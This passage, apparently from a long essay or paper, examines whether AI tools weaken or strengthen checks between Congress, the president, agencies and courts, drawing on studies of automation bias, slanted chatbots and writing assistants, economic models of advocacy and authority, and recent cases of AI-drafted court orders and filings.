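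OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's models stayed close to neutral on neutral or slightly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. An aide who words a request angrily may therefore get a more partisan memo than one who words it calmly.

It is harder for an officeholder to steer an AI system toward objections that nobody has asked about, because the officeholder does not know what to ask for. Coan and Surden found that models gave several competing readings of the Third Amendment when asked for various perspectives, but the user had already identified the amendment and the problem. The researchers also supplied the issue in the other legal tests. A more relevant test would give a model a thousand-page bill, assign it the role of counsel to the president, and count how many of the clauses weakening the presidency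 it found. None of these studies did that, so they do not show how much a general instruction to look for such clauses would help.

Steerability is mostly a defect when an AI system is used to judge whether something is legal. A president who wants to know if a court would uphold an order needs an answer that does not depend on what the president hopes to hear. Coan and Surden advise legal users to ask the same question in several ways and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the legal question may be close or the model may be unreliable on it, and either is worth knowing before a fight with Congress. But a lawyer who wants to please the president can run the same test and report only the answer the president will like.

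## Does AI advice weaken an officeholder's will to resist?

Officeholders can steer an AI system, but its answers can also change what they want. Suppose a White House lawyer thinks a bill takes power from the president, then receives AI advice that the bill is harmless. If the lawyer is prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice without adequate checking, he or she will drop the objection. A lawyer prone to selective adherence, which means accepting advice only when it fits what one already believes or wants, will ignore the advice or ask again. A colleague who never wanted a fight with Congress could cite the same advice as proof that the bill gave them no reason to object.

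Madison's design would survive selective adherence better, because whether officeholders followed the advice would still depend on their own motives. But party loyalty is usually a stronger motive in Congress than loyalty to the institution, so a senator might believe a model's warning about presidential overreach only when the other party holds the White House.

### Officials who receive scores and statistics

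Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both predictions in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants saw a forecast of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the forecast came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert in either the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people). In the second experiment, they were more inclined to accept a forecast of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether an algorithm or a person had made it.

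The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also showed no automation bias, but they did not show selective adherence. Not long before, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to this kind of error. That is plausible, but every Dutch civil servant had lived through the scandal, so there was no unaffected comparison group. The design would also miss excessive trust in the algorithm if participants trusted the expert just as much. The results suggest that an officeholder who replaces an aide's memo with a model's would defer about as much as before, which may already have been too much.

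*Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports another Dutch experiment, in which police officers received recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. As selective adherence predicts, the officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the system's reasoning to them made no difference to their trust.

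American judges have used computerised risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and Kentucky made the scores mandatory in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges there changed how they set bail, then drifted back towards their old habits. Their independence did not necessarily improve their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

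In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright found that a recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's mind. Some Kentucky judges received an explicit recommendation in certain cases but not in others, and she estimated that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by about 40 per cent in marginal cases. She suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Kentucky elects its judges, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can point to the recommendation. If she is right, the judges followed the recommendations partly out of ambition.

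Officials can also catch a machine's mistakes. Staff at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania used a tool that scored the risk to each child, and a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the caller's account and the county's records, whereas an officeholder who reads only an AI summary has no other source to check it against.

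In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures about public services. The politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their existing attitudes, and more evidence strengthened this tendency, which the researchers had expected it to weaken. The experiment did not involve AI, but it suggests that a president who already wants to fight Congress would be at least as determined after reading a model's list of twenty precedents, whichever side the precedents favoured. Such stubbornness helps officeholders persist, but it does not help them first judge whether the other branch has overstepped.

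All these studies used scores, tables or short recommendations, and they predate the assistants that officials now use. A judge can dismiss a risk score of six out of ten without answering an argument. A language model also gives reasons, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

### Pakistani judges with an AI assistant

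The largest experiment with officials and a language model took place in Pakistan's trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 received the assistant and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 received only the general course.

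In nearly 60 per cent of the logged prompts, judges asked for an explanation of the law, a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already decided the outcome and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an opinion with little guidance. Judges with the specific training sent about 212 more prompts each than the control group, so if these proportions held for them, each delegated substantive work roughly forty times.

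Language models tend to be socially progressive, so Mehmood and colleagues looked for changes in how the judges wrote about women and religion. They found little evidence of change, although a detection program classified more of the text in the judges' opinions as AI-generated. Appeals per thousand resolved cases did not rise either. This is some evidence that officials can use a model heavily without absorbing its outlook. But neither measure shows how often judges accepted bad advice. Losing parties may not notice a mistake or be able to afford an appeal. The judges were also handling ordinary civil and criminal cases, with no rival branch trying to take their powers.

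### Slanted chatbots and writing assistants

Experiments with the public have tested more directly whether a model's slant can change the user's opinion. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

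In one task, participants discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce. Democrats who used the conservative model moved towards the conservative position. Their odds of a larger shift were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral model. Republicans who used the liberal model moved towards the liberal position. But on topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model made both parties more favourable, and the liberal model moved neither party further.

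In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services and got feedback from the model on their first attempt. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These are large changes for a conversation that typically lasted about five messages.

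Partisanship did not stop people from being influenced by advice from the other side. Noticing the slant didn't seem to help either. About 54 per cent of those who used a slanted model recognised its bias, and they moved about as far as those who did not. Fisher and colleagues caution that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and they did not randomly assign who would notice the bias. People who said they knew more about AI than average were slightly less affected in some comparisons.

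The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority, but the conservative model put more emphasis on security and the liberal model on fairness. An aide checking a memo for false statements or loaded language could therefore miss the slant, because it comes from which considerations the memo includes.

Writing with an assistant can have a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to suggest text for one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), those people were twice as likely to write in agreement with the assistant, and most did not notice its bias. Their answers to a later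 survey shifted too. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Those who received slanted suggestions moved towards the assistant's position. The second experiment measured attitudes before and after writing, and the control group's attitudes did not change (PsyPost, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The suggestions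 had more influence when they appeared as people typed than when people read similar points as ordinary text.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. A notice warning aides about bias in the House's AI tools might therefore do very little.

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a side. Commercial models also have slants, though probably weaker ones on most subjects. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues with thousands of realistic writing requests to make about 2.5 million prompts, and found that the models it tested leaned the same way on the vast majority of issues. It did not test whether models lean towards Congress or the president in disputes over their powers.

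### Would a stake and a rival make a difference?

Participants in the opinion experiments had no office to protect and lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas a committee chair who concedes a power to the president may face criticism from colleagues for years.

Some evidence suggests that training and responsibility make people more careful. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy questions 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the general public. The cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the cause of the gap is unclear. An older experiment provides better evidence about cause. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), students did a simulated flying task with an imperfect automated aid. Those who knew they would have to account for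 their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* says this kind of result matters for judges and elected officials, whose decisions the public can see.

A rival branch could provide that accountability. A president's lawyer who expects the Senate's lawyers to attack a memo has good reason to check it. But the lawyer would have much less reason to check advice to do nothing, because a decision not to object usually produces no document to attack.

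Experience may not protect officeholders from relying too much on AI. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviewing research mostly on aviation and other technical work in 2010, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Complex tasks and time pressure, both common in Congress, make over-reliance worse. Sheffer and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, found that legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more likely than citizens to stick with a failing commitment and more attached to any option that the researchers labelled the status quo. A legislator who has begun resisting the executive may therefore be hard to dissuade, but an AI memo describing a new executive power as existing practice could keep the legislator from resisting at all.

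Whether AI advice weakens an officeholder's resistance probably depends a lot on how familiar the disputed power is. Presidents and their lawyers have had views on the War Powers Resolution for half a century, and a chatbot is unlikely to change them. But a senator who is asked whether an agency may extend its inspection powers by redefining a word is in much the same position as Fisher and colleagues' participants when they were faced with the topic of covenant marriage. More than 80 per cent of them began by asking the model what covenant marriage was. People without a settled opinion have little basis for judging advice, however partisan they are on other subjects.

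### The clause that the summary left out

An officeholder may also want to defend the office as much as ever but fail to resist a threat because the AI system never drew attention to it. Researchers on automation bias call this an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. They distinguish it from a commission error, which means following a machine's wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both to how people divide their attention.

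A hypothetical House committee chair oversees transport, belongs to the party opposing the president, and would welcome a fight over her committee's powers. A transport agency issues a 150,000-word rule on how trucking companies must report accidents. Nearly all of it concerns forms, deadlines and costs. But in one paragraph of the definitions, the agency extends the term "motor carrier" to companies whose software assigns loads to drivers, and notes that it may therefore inspect those companies' records, a power Congress never voted to give it.

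The chair can respond through the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress overturn a new rule by joint resolution, with a faster Senate procedure for a limited period. But she has dozens of rules to review, so she asks an AI tool for a two-page summary of this one. The summary covers the forms, deadlines and costs accurately but omits the definition. She finds nothing to object to and moves on to the next rule.

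Selective adherence cannot protect her here. She would have rejected a claim that the agency had always held this power, but she can reject only claims she sees. If she asked the tool whether the rule contains anything controversial, it might reveal the paragraph, or it might reassure her based on the same incomplete reading.

The tool's design could cause this omission. JudgeGPT splits its documents into pieces of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), ranks the pieces by how well their words match the search, and gives the model the top ten. A tool that handled the trucking rule this way would split it into about 200 pieces and give the model one-twentieth of the text. A search for "new powers" could easily miss a paragraph that uses neither word. Many current models can take in the whole rule at once, but a two-page summary is less than 1 per cent as long, so the model still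 has to select what to leave out.

A simple formula separates the chair's attention from her motive. Let s be the chance that the summary includes the claim of new power, r the chance that her office finds the claim some other way if the summary omits it, and m the chance that she fights once she knows. The chance that she resists is

m[s + (1 − s)r]

Suppose that s is 60 per cent, r is 10 per cent and m is 90 per cent. She then resists about 58 per cent of the time. If she were certain to fight whatever she noticed, that would rise only to 64 per cent. If her staff instead read the definitions themselves often enough to raise r to 50 per cent, it would rise to 72 per cent. Ambition helps most if it makes the office read more of the rule, but a convenient summary weakens the incentive to do so.

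The summary could still leave the chair better off than she was before AI. If her overworked staff would have found the paragraph 40 per cent of the time without it, she would have resisted 36 per cent of the time. On these numbers, the tool helps if its summaries include such claims more than a third of the time. An agency that wants to avoid a fight can lower that proportion by wording the claim dully, much as Madison feared legislatures would disguise their encroachments.

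In early 2024 Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, had Meta's Llama 2 model summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, with attention to any references to ASIC. Assessors gave the model's summaries 47 per cent of the available marks and staff summaries 81 per cent. The technology has improved a great deal since, so the test gives only a rough idea of how AI summaries can fall short. Mehmood and colleagues' training course for judges treated summarising as one of the safer uses of AI. That makes sense in a trial, where a lawyer will usually complain if the judge overlooks a fact that helps their client, but the chair has no opposing lawyers in her office to tell her what the summary left out.

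She may still hear about the paragraph from one of the software companies that would face inspections. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this "fire alarm" oversight in 1984, arguing that Congress sensibly relies on complaints from affected groups instead of searching for every violation itself. The company's call could come too late for the faster procedure, but she could still hold a hearing or try to restrict the agency's funding, because she still has the motive to resist. If the summary had included the paragraph but described it as a routine clarification, and she had accepted that, the company would have to change her mind as well as inform her. She could also cite the AI's memo as a reason for not getting involved.

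## Does rivalry still expose overreach when both sides use the same tool?

The committee chair in the trucking example missed an agency's new power because an AI summary left it out. No experiment directly tests whether she would have been more or less likely to miss the power if the agency had written its rule with the same tool. In the 1990s, economists modelled how rivals expose one another's mistakes and abuses, but those models were about people, so some of the assumptions fit software badly.

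### Rival interests and joint consent

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, treat a constitution as an incomplete contract, which leaves officials room to abuse their power. Elections discipline officials, but not enough. They argue that separating the executive from the legislature also helps if the two have conflicting interests and both must agree on policy.

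A simplified case with invented numbers shows why elections are not enough. One official controls a budget of 100 and could steal all of it, but would then lose office. Voters can offer re-election in return for restraint, but they have to let the official keep something, or stealing everything would pay better. If the official takes r each term and values the next term at a fraction δ of the present one, restraint pays when

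r/(1 − δ) ≥ 100

With δ at 0.9, voters have to tolerate a theft of at least 10 every term.

Sharing power among legislators does not solve the problem. *Economic Policy under Representative Democracy* (Acemoglu 2017) works through a later version of the model in which three legislators decide everything by majority vote. They tax away all income. With the same δ, they keep about 14 per cent of the revenue for themselves and spend the rest on public goods and payments to the proposer's home district. The other two districts get no payments because their voters undercut each other, since a legislator whose voters demand less is cheaper to bring into the majority.

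Suppose that one body sets taxes and another decides how to spend them. According to Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik's *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2011), this division is how Persson and colleagues' model reduces what officials can take. The body that sets taxes would gain little from money that the other would steal, but voters would still blame it for high taxes, so it has a reason to keep them low.

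Separating powers without requiring joint consent can make things worse. In a companion paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini warn of a "common pool" problem, in which each body draws on the same revenue and ignores the cost to the other. They also warn that the two bodies might collude. Control of both bodies by one party can have much the same effect, which is why Levinson and Pildes expected little conflict under unified government.

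Presidents can also act without Congress's consent. Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, compare a president who must get Congress's agreement, one who decides alone, and one who may choose whether to ask. They find that voters rely less on blunt electoral rewards and punishments when government has internal checks. Adding a body with a veto does not necessarily make policy change less likely. Trump's emergency tariffs resembled the third case, since he claimed authority under an existing law and did not ask for a new one.

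Acemoglu and colleagues raise a different objection. Officials who can steal little are cheaper to bribe, so a wealthy elite may find it easier to influence a government with checks than one without them. They use this argument to explain why voters in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents. It applies to countries with weak institutions, but it shows that Persson and colleagues' result depends on nobody outside government paying the branches to stop opposing each other.

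Two branches that used the same AI tool would still have conflicting interests and would still need each other's consent, but both could misunderstand what they were consenting to. Two officials who read the same faulty summary might both accept a clause that one of them would have opposed if the summary had been accurate.

A shared AI tool could also mislead voters. Persson and colleagues argue that, with proper checks, separated powers help voters get information from officials. When rival branches agree about what a bill would do, voters have some reason to believe them, because one branch would often gain by exposing a false claim. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if both took the claim from the same model.

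### Why hire two advocates?

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans may gather more information than one neutral analyst. Suppose a commission must recommend giving a disputed power to Congress, giving it to the president or leaving the law alone. There may be a good argument for either change, and finding each one takes work. If the commission sees a good argument for only one change, it recommends that change. If it sees good arguments for both or for neither, it recommends leaving the law alone. It cannot observe how hard anyone has searched, so it pays the people who search according to what it recommends.

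A neutral analyst who earns a bonus whenever the commission recommends a change has a reason to look for arguments on one side. But after finding a good argument for the president, the analyst could lose the bonus by finding an equally good one for Congress. Two advocates, each paid only if their own side wins, do not have this conflict.

Let x be the chance that a search finds a good argument. For the neutral analyst, a second search earns the bonus if the first found nothing and the second succeeds, but forfeits it if both succeed. It therefore raises the chance of a bonus by

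x(1 − x) − x² = x(1 − 2x)

An advocate's search raises that advocate's chance of winning by x(1 − x), which is larger.

Suppose that x is 30 per cent and each search costs the searcher $1,000 in effort. The second search raises the neutral analyst's chance of a bonus by 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $8,333 to make that search worthwhile. An advocate gains 21 points by searching and needs a bonus of only $4,762. On average, the commission pays the neutral analyst $3,500 for both searches and the two advocates $2,000 between them, which just covers their effort. If x were 50 per cent or more, no bonus of this kind would make the second search worthwhile for the neutral analyst.

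Much of this depends on paying agents according to the decision reached. *Partisan Advocates* also considers paying them for the information they provide, and again concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. But Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning applies only if someone impartial hears the arguments and there is some way to verify them. Courts fill the impartial role in some disputes between branches, but nobody neutral makes the final decision in a veto fight. An AI tool that invents a precedent also undermines verification.

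An AI tool can search both sides without a bonus, so the reason for paying two human advocates does not apply to two copies of the tool. But the people using it still have motives. A president's lawyer might ask for Congress's best case in order to prepare for it, but would have little reason to publish the result. Someone in Congress has to want that argument enough to ask for it and use it.

### When approving is easier than reading

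Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a boss who can overrule a subordinate's proposal. If she has studied the options, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she approves the proposal, because choosing for herself might produce something worse. Approving it is reasonable as long as their aims overlap enough, but it gives the subordinate real authority while the boss keeps only formal authority.

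Let B be the value to the boss of her favourite option, e the chance that the subordinate has found something to propose, and α the share of B that she gets on average from the subordinate's favourite. She gets B if she studies the options successfully and expects αeB if she does not. Successful study is therefore worth

(1 − αe)B

Suppose that B is 10 and α is 0.8. If a human aide has a useful proposal half the time, successful study is worth 6 to the officeholder. If an AI tool has one 95 per cent of the time, it is worth 2.4. Aghion and Tirole assume that each further improvement in her chance of understanding the options takes more effort than the last. If her total effort is 5 times the square of that chance, she would understand the options 60 per cent of the time with the aide and 24 per cent with the tool. The aide would have real authority in 20 per cent of decisions and the tool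 in about 72 per cent.

The officeholder would still be better off with the tool. After subtracting her effort, her average payoff would rise from 5.8 to about 7.9. She would lose control by using her time sensibly, even without automation bias. This might harm her branch if the decisions she no longer studies include ones that give away its powers and she personally gains little from keeping those powers.

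A boss who is overloaded or has to decide quickly studies each proposal less. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate whose aims differ from the boss's might delay a proposal to escape scrutiny, although the delay could make her suspicious. A rival branch could use the same tactic by releasing the final text of a long bill the night before a vote, when AI summaries would be most tempting.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding proposals, so a boss can sometimes gain by interfering less. An AI tool does not reduce its effort when someone rejects its drafts, which helps the officeholder. But the boss in the model knows α, which measures how closely the subordinate's interests match his own. An officeholder may have only a rough idea of how closely a tool's advice matches what she would have wanted, and the supplier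 can change how well it matches with an update.

Aghion and Tirole also consider one agent who serves several bosses with different aims, such as the chambers of Congress. Conflict among the bosses may make each more eager to become informed, or it may let the agent play them off against each other. A shared AI tool normally answers each branch separately, without having to reconcile its answers. Neither branch sees what the other received, so sharing the tool may not make either more careful.

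### When does looking for an objection pay?

An officeholder has to decide whether to look for an objection before knowing if there is one. In the simplest case, a search is worthwhile when

pB > C

where p is the chance that it succeeds, B is what the officeholder stands to gain from success and C is the cost of the search. In an invented example, p is 0.5 and B is 10, so the expected gain is 5. If the search needs a week of an experienced lawyer's time at a cost of 8, the officeholder will not bother. If an AI tool reduces the cost to 1, the search pays. The officeholder is no more ambitious than before, but the same ambition now produces a check.

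This is the best argument that AI could strengthen Madison's design. It applies especially to officeholders who have the motive to resist but few staff, such as new members of Congress and members of the minority.

The cost of a search includes checking the result. If the tool's memo costs 1 but having a lawyer confirm that its precedents exist and support the argument costs another 5, the total is 6 and the search is no longer worthwhile. An officeholder who skips the check risks making a false accusation in public. A rival who receives many weak objections might also stop reading them.

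The other two quantities also depend on unstated assumptions. The chance of success, p, covers both finding an objection and winning with it, and an easier search helps only with the first. The stake is the individual officeholder's rather than the branch's, so it can differ within one committee. A chair who would make her name by exposing an agency might value success at 10, while an ordinary member values it at 1. If p is 0.5, that member would expect to gain 0.5 and would not search even if the effort counted for only 1 on the same scale.

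The branch that writes the bill can also use cheap AI. Its drafters can search for mistakes before the rival sees the text, which is good for the law but lowers p for anyone who later searches with the same tool.

### One hundred unintended defects

Suppose a bill contains 100 unintended legal defects, such as wrong cross-references, undefined terms and sections that give the same job to two officials. The drafting branch finds 80 of them with an AI tool and fixes those 80. The rival branch then uses the same tool in the same way. It finds none of the remaining 20, because the tool misses the same defects both times.

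Suppose the rival uses a different tool that also finds 80 per cent of defects, and whose misses are unrelated to the first tool's. It finds 16 of the 20 defects the first tool missed, leaving four. Because the two tools are equally accurate, the improvement comes entirely from their missing different defects.

Real tools would probably fall somewhere between these cases. Let ρ measure how closely the two tools' misses go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The number of defects that the rival finds is then

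16(1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, it finds eight. Buying from a different company would not guarantee a low ρ, because some defects are hard for any tool to find. Suppose neither tool can find ten of the 100 defects, and each independently finds 80 of the other 90. The rival would then find about nine. Two companies could therefore truthfully advertise 80 per cent accuracy and still give Congress much less protection than it would expect from those figures.

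Using the same tool "in the same way" is also an extreme case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that a model can give different answers to the same legal question when the prompts are identical, and rival branches would probably not use identical prompts. The rival might therefore find a few of the 20 defects. But the drafters could find those first by running the tool several times themselves.

Sharing a tool may still be better than having no tool. Suppose that before AI, the drafters' staff found half of 100 defects and the rival's staff independently found half of the rest. That would leave 25 defects, compared with 20 when both branches use only the shared tool. If the rival's staff kept reading and found half of those 20, only ten would remain. But they might stop reading because the tool reports nothing wrong, which would remove the independent check on defects that only people might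 catch.

The example treats all defects as equally important. One misplaced phrase that gives an agency power over a new industry matters more to Congress than 50 bad cross-references. A tool that finds 80 per cent of all defects might find almost every bad reference and very few transfers of power.

### Encroachments that the drafter keeps

Drafters who find an unintended defect will want to fix it, but not if they are taking another branch's power on purpose. The agency in the trucking example might have asked its AI tool whether the new definition went beyond the statute, learned that it probably did, and published it anyway. If the chair had asked the same tool the same question, she could have received the same warning.

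A shared tool may therefore expose deliberate encroachment better than it exposes honest mistakes that the drafters missed. An honest mistake can also become a deliberate encroachment if the drafters find it and choose to keep it. Suppose ten of the 80 defects that the drafters' tool finds happen to increase their own branch's power. The drafters could correct the other 70 and leave those ten in place, but the rival's copy of the tool could find all ten.

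The rival has to ask the tool specifically about overreach, because a general request for a summary may not reveal it. The tool's answer must also not rest on the drafter's own legal claim. An agency taking a new power is more likely to describe it as one it has always had, and cite a plausible statute, than to call it new. A tool that treats this description as fact will report a clarification, and a rival who does not check the statute will see nothing to contest. An independent tool would help only if it were less likely to repeat the agency's claim.

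Sharing a tool also lets the drafters test a clause on it before the rival does and reword the clause until the warning disappears, much as the executive in Peterson's model does with automated review. This works less well if the drafters do not know which tool the rival will use or what the rival will ask. But if the warning disappears because the clause has become narrower, the check has worked, since the drafters have given up some of the power they wanted.

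| Problem in the text | What the drafters do after a warning | What the rival gains from the same tool | What an independent tool could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended defect | Fix it | Little, if the tool misses the same things again | Defects that the first tool missed |
| Deliberate encroachment | Keep it, or disguise it | A warning, if the rival asks and the tool rejects the drafter's claim | A check on wording that the drafters tested against the shared tool |

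### When the tool gives both sides the same answer

The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model are useful because they look for different things. If a tool gives Congress and the president the same balanced memo whatever they ask, the second request adds no information. Both branches may have strong motives, but those motives no longer affect what information they get.

Steerability can be added to the search example. Let s run from 0, for a tool that ignores whose side the user is on, to 1, for a tool that fully takes up the user's side. Let h be the chance that a fully steered search finds a winning objection that the standard memo missed. If the benefit rises in proportion to s, a further search pays when

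shB > C

If h is 0.5, B is 10 and C is 1, another search is worthwhile only when s is above 0.2. With a tool whose s is 0.1, the expected gain is only 0.5, which is less than C, so the officeholder would accept the standard memo even though C is only a tenth of B. If s is 0, nobody gains from searching again, however small C is.

The earlier evidence suggests that users can often steer models towards a chosen argument, but it is less informative about objections that nobody has named. A tool could therefore have a high s when a Senate lawyer asks it to attack a particular clause and a low s when the lawyer asks it to find the clauses worth attacking. Two branches might receive strongly opposed memos about section 4 while both overlook section 212.

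High steerability also has a drawback, because a tool that always finds something for its user will produce objections to lawful clauses as readily as to real encroachments. The formula counts only objections that win, so it leaves out the time both branches spend on those that fail. Dewatripont and Tirole avoid this problem by assuming that the decision maker can verify the evidence. Without verification, perfectly steerable tools might give a court two fluent memos that don't help it decide which branch was right.

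### Measuring the quantities

Researchers could use old bills to measure each tool's detection rate and how far the tools' misses overlap. Experienced lawyers would first agree on a list of defects and transfers of power in each bill, then insert some new ones so that a model could not rely on published commentary. Separate teams would then review the bills with the same tool or with different ones. The researchers should report transfers of power separately, because they matter more and a good detection rate for cross-reference errors could hide a bad one for them.

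The researchers could use the same bills to test steerability. They would ask a tool to review each bill for Congress, for the president and without naming a side, then count the genuine objections that appeared only when they had assigned it a side. They would need to repeat each request, or they might mistake random variation for steering. Logging the time lawyers spend checking the answers would give a realistic value for C.

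Real authority is harder to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a boss overrules subordinates, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect the boss to reject. In an office that uses AI, an aide may discard several answers before the officeholder sees one. If the officeholder rejects few answers, she may be approving everything, or the aide may already know what she will accept. Records of the discarded answers would help distinguish these cases, though the aide's choices might deserve as much attention as the tool's.

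The officeholder's stake, B, is the hardest to observe. Nobody can infer it from a public statement about constitutional duty, and a large B may come from party or career rather than the office. Researchers could look for officeholders who gave up something valuable to pursue an objection, as Fontana and Huq did with institutional loyalty. This method would miss everyone whose stake was too small to start a search, including those just below the threshold, for whom cheaper AI would make the most difference.

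## Have the branches checked one another's AI-assisted judgments?

In 2025 and 2026, a senator questioned two judges about orders their staff had drafted with AI, and several judges criticised or blocked executive decisions that seemed to rely on AI. In most of these disputes, someone outside the rival branch, usually a lawyer in a case or a person who had lost money, found the problem first.

### A senator questions two judges

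On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, his order misquoted the law, listed the wrong parties and mentioned four people who had nothing to do with the case. Mississippi's attorney general, whose office was defending the law, pointed out the errors. The same month Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an error-filled opinion in a securities case.

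The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges said the errors had not affected their rulings but declined to say much about the cause. On 6 October Charles Grassley, the Republican who chairs the committee, wrote to ask them what had happened. According to FedScoop, both replied within about two weeks that their staff had used AI and that the drafts had gone onto the public docket before anyone reviewed them. Particle News reports that an intern for Neals had used ChatGPT without permission, and that a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool.

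Grassley got an explanation that the judges had not given before, but he did not find the errors or get them corrected, since both judges had already withdrawn their orders. The courts had good reason to cooperate with him because they depend on the Senate to confirm judges and on Congress for funding. When the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent him the replies, it began its letter by thanking the committee for acting promptly on judicial nominees.

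Neals has banned his clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all the cases it cites. The Senate Judiciary Committee credits Grassley's oversight for these measures, but it has an interest in doing so. The courts' national guidance on AI dates from 31 July, more than two months before Grassley wrote.

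Grassley's motive is hard to establish. He said judges must meet at least the standard they demand of lawyers, and overseeing the courts is his committee's job. Party does not obviously explain the inquiry, since Ronald Reagan appointed Wingate and Joe Biden appointed Neals, although Wingate's order had blocked a law that Republicans passed. Grassley also gave up nothing to pursue the inquiry, so it does not meet Fontana and Huq's test for institutional loyalty, which requires a sacrifice.

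### Judges read what the executive files

In November 2025 Judge Sara Ellis published a 223-page opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists in Chicago. A two-sentence footnote described body camera video of an agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a use-of-force report. According to Above the Law, which quotes the footnote, the agent had given ChatGPT only a brief sentence about the encounter and several images. Fortune (2025) reported that Ellis wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

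A use-of-force report is supposed to record what an agent saw and why the agent acted. A model given one sentence and some pictures has to fill in the rest by guesswork, and the result may sound like a justification. Ellis could see the problem because she had footage that no model had summarised. Associated Press' *Judge's blistering opinion details use of force in Chicago-area immigration crackdown* describes her using it repeatedly to refute official accounts. She was deciding whom to believe in a lawsuit, an ordinary judicial task that requires no rivalry with the executive. The footnote did not order agents to stop using ChatGPT, and an appeals court had suspended her limits on their use of force the day before.

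Hala Jarbou, a federal judge in Michigan, had a stronger institutional reason to check what she read. In July 2026 she dismissed an immigration detainee's case because the government had agreed to release him on bond. She also criticised a government filing that cited an appeals court decision, *Taylor v. Hott*. The page reference led to a case about commercial arbitration, and the court could find no federal case containing the quoted words. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) reproduces her order, which concludes that AI had probably produced the citation.

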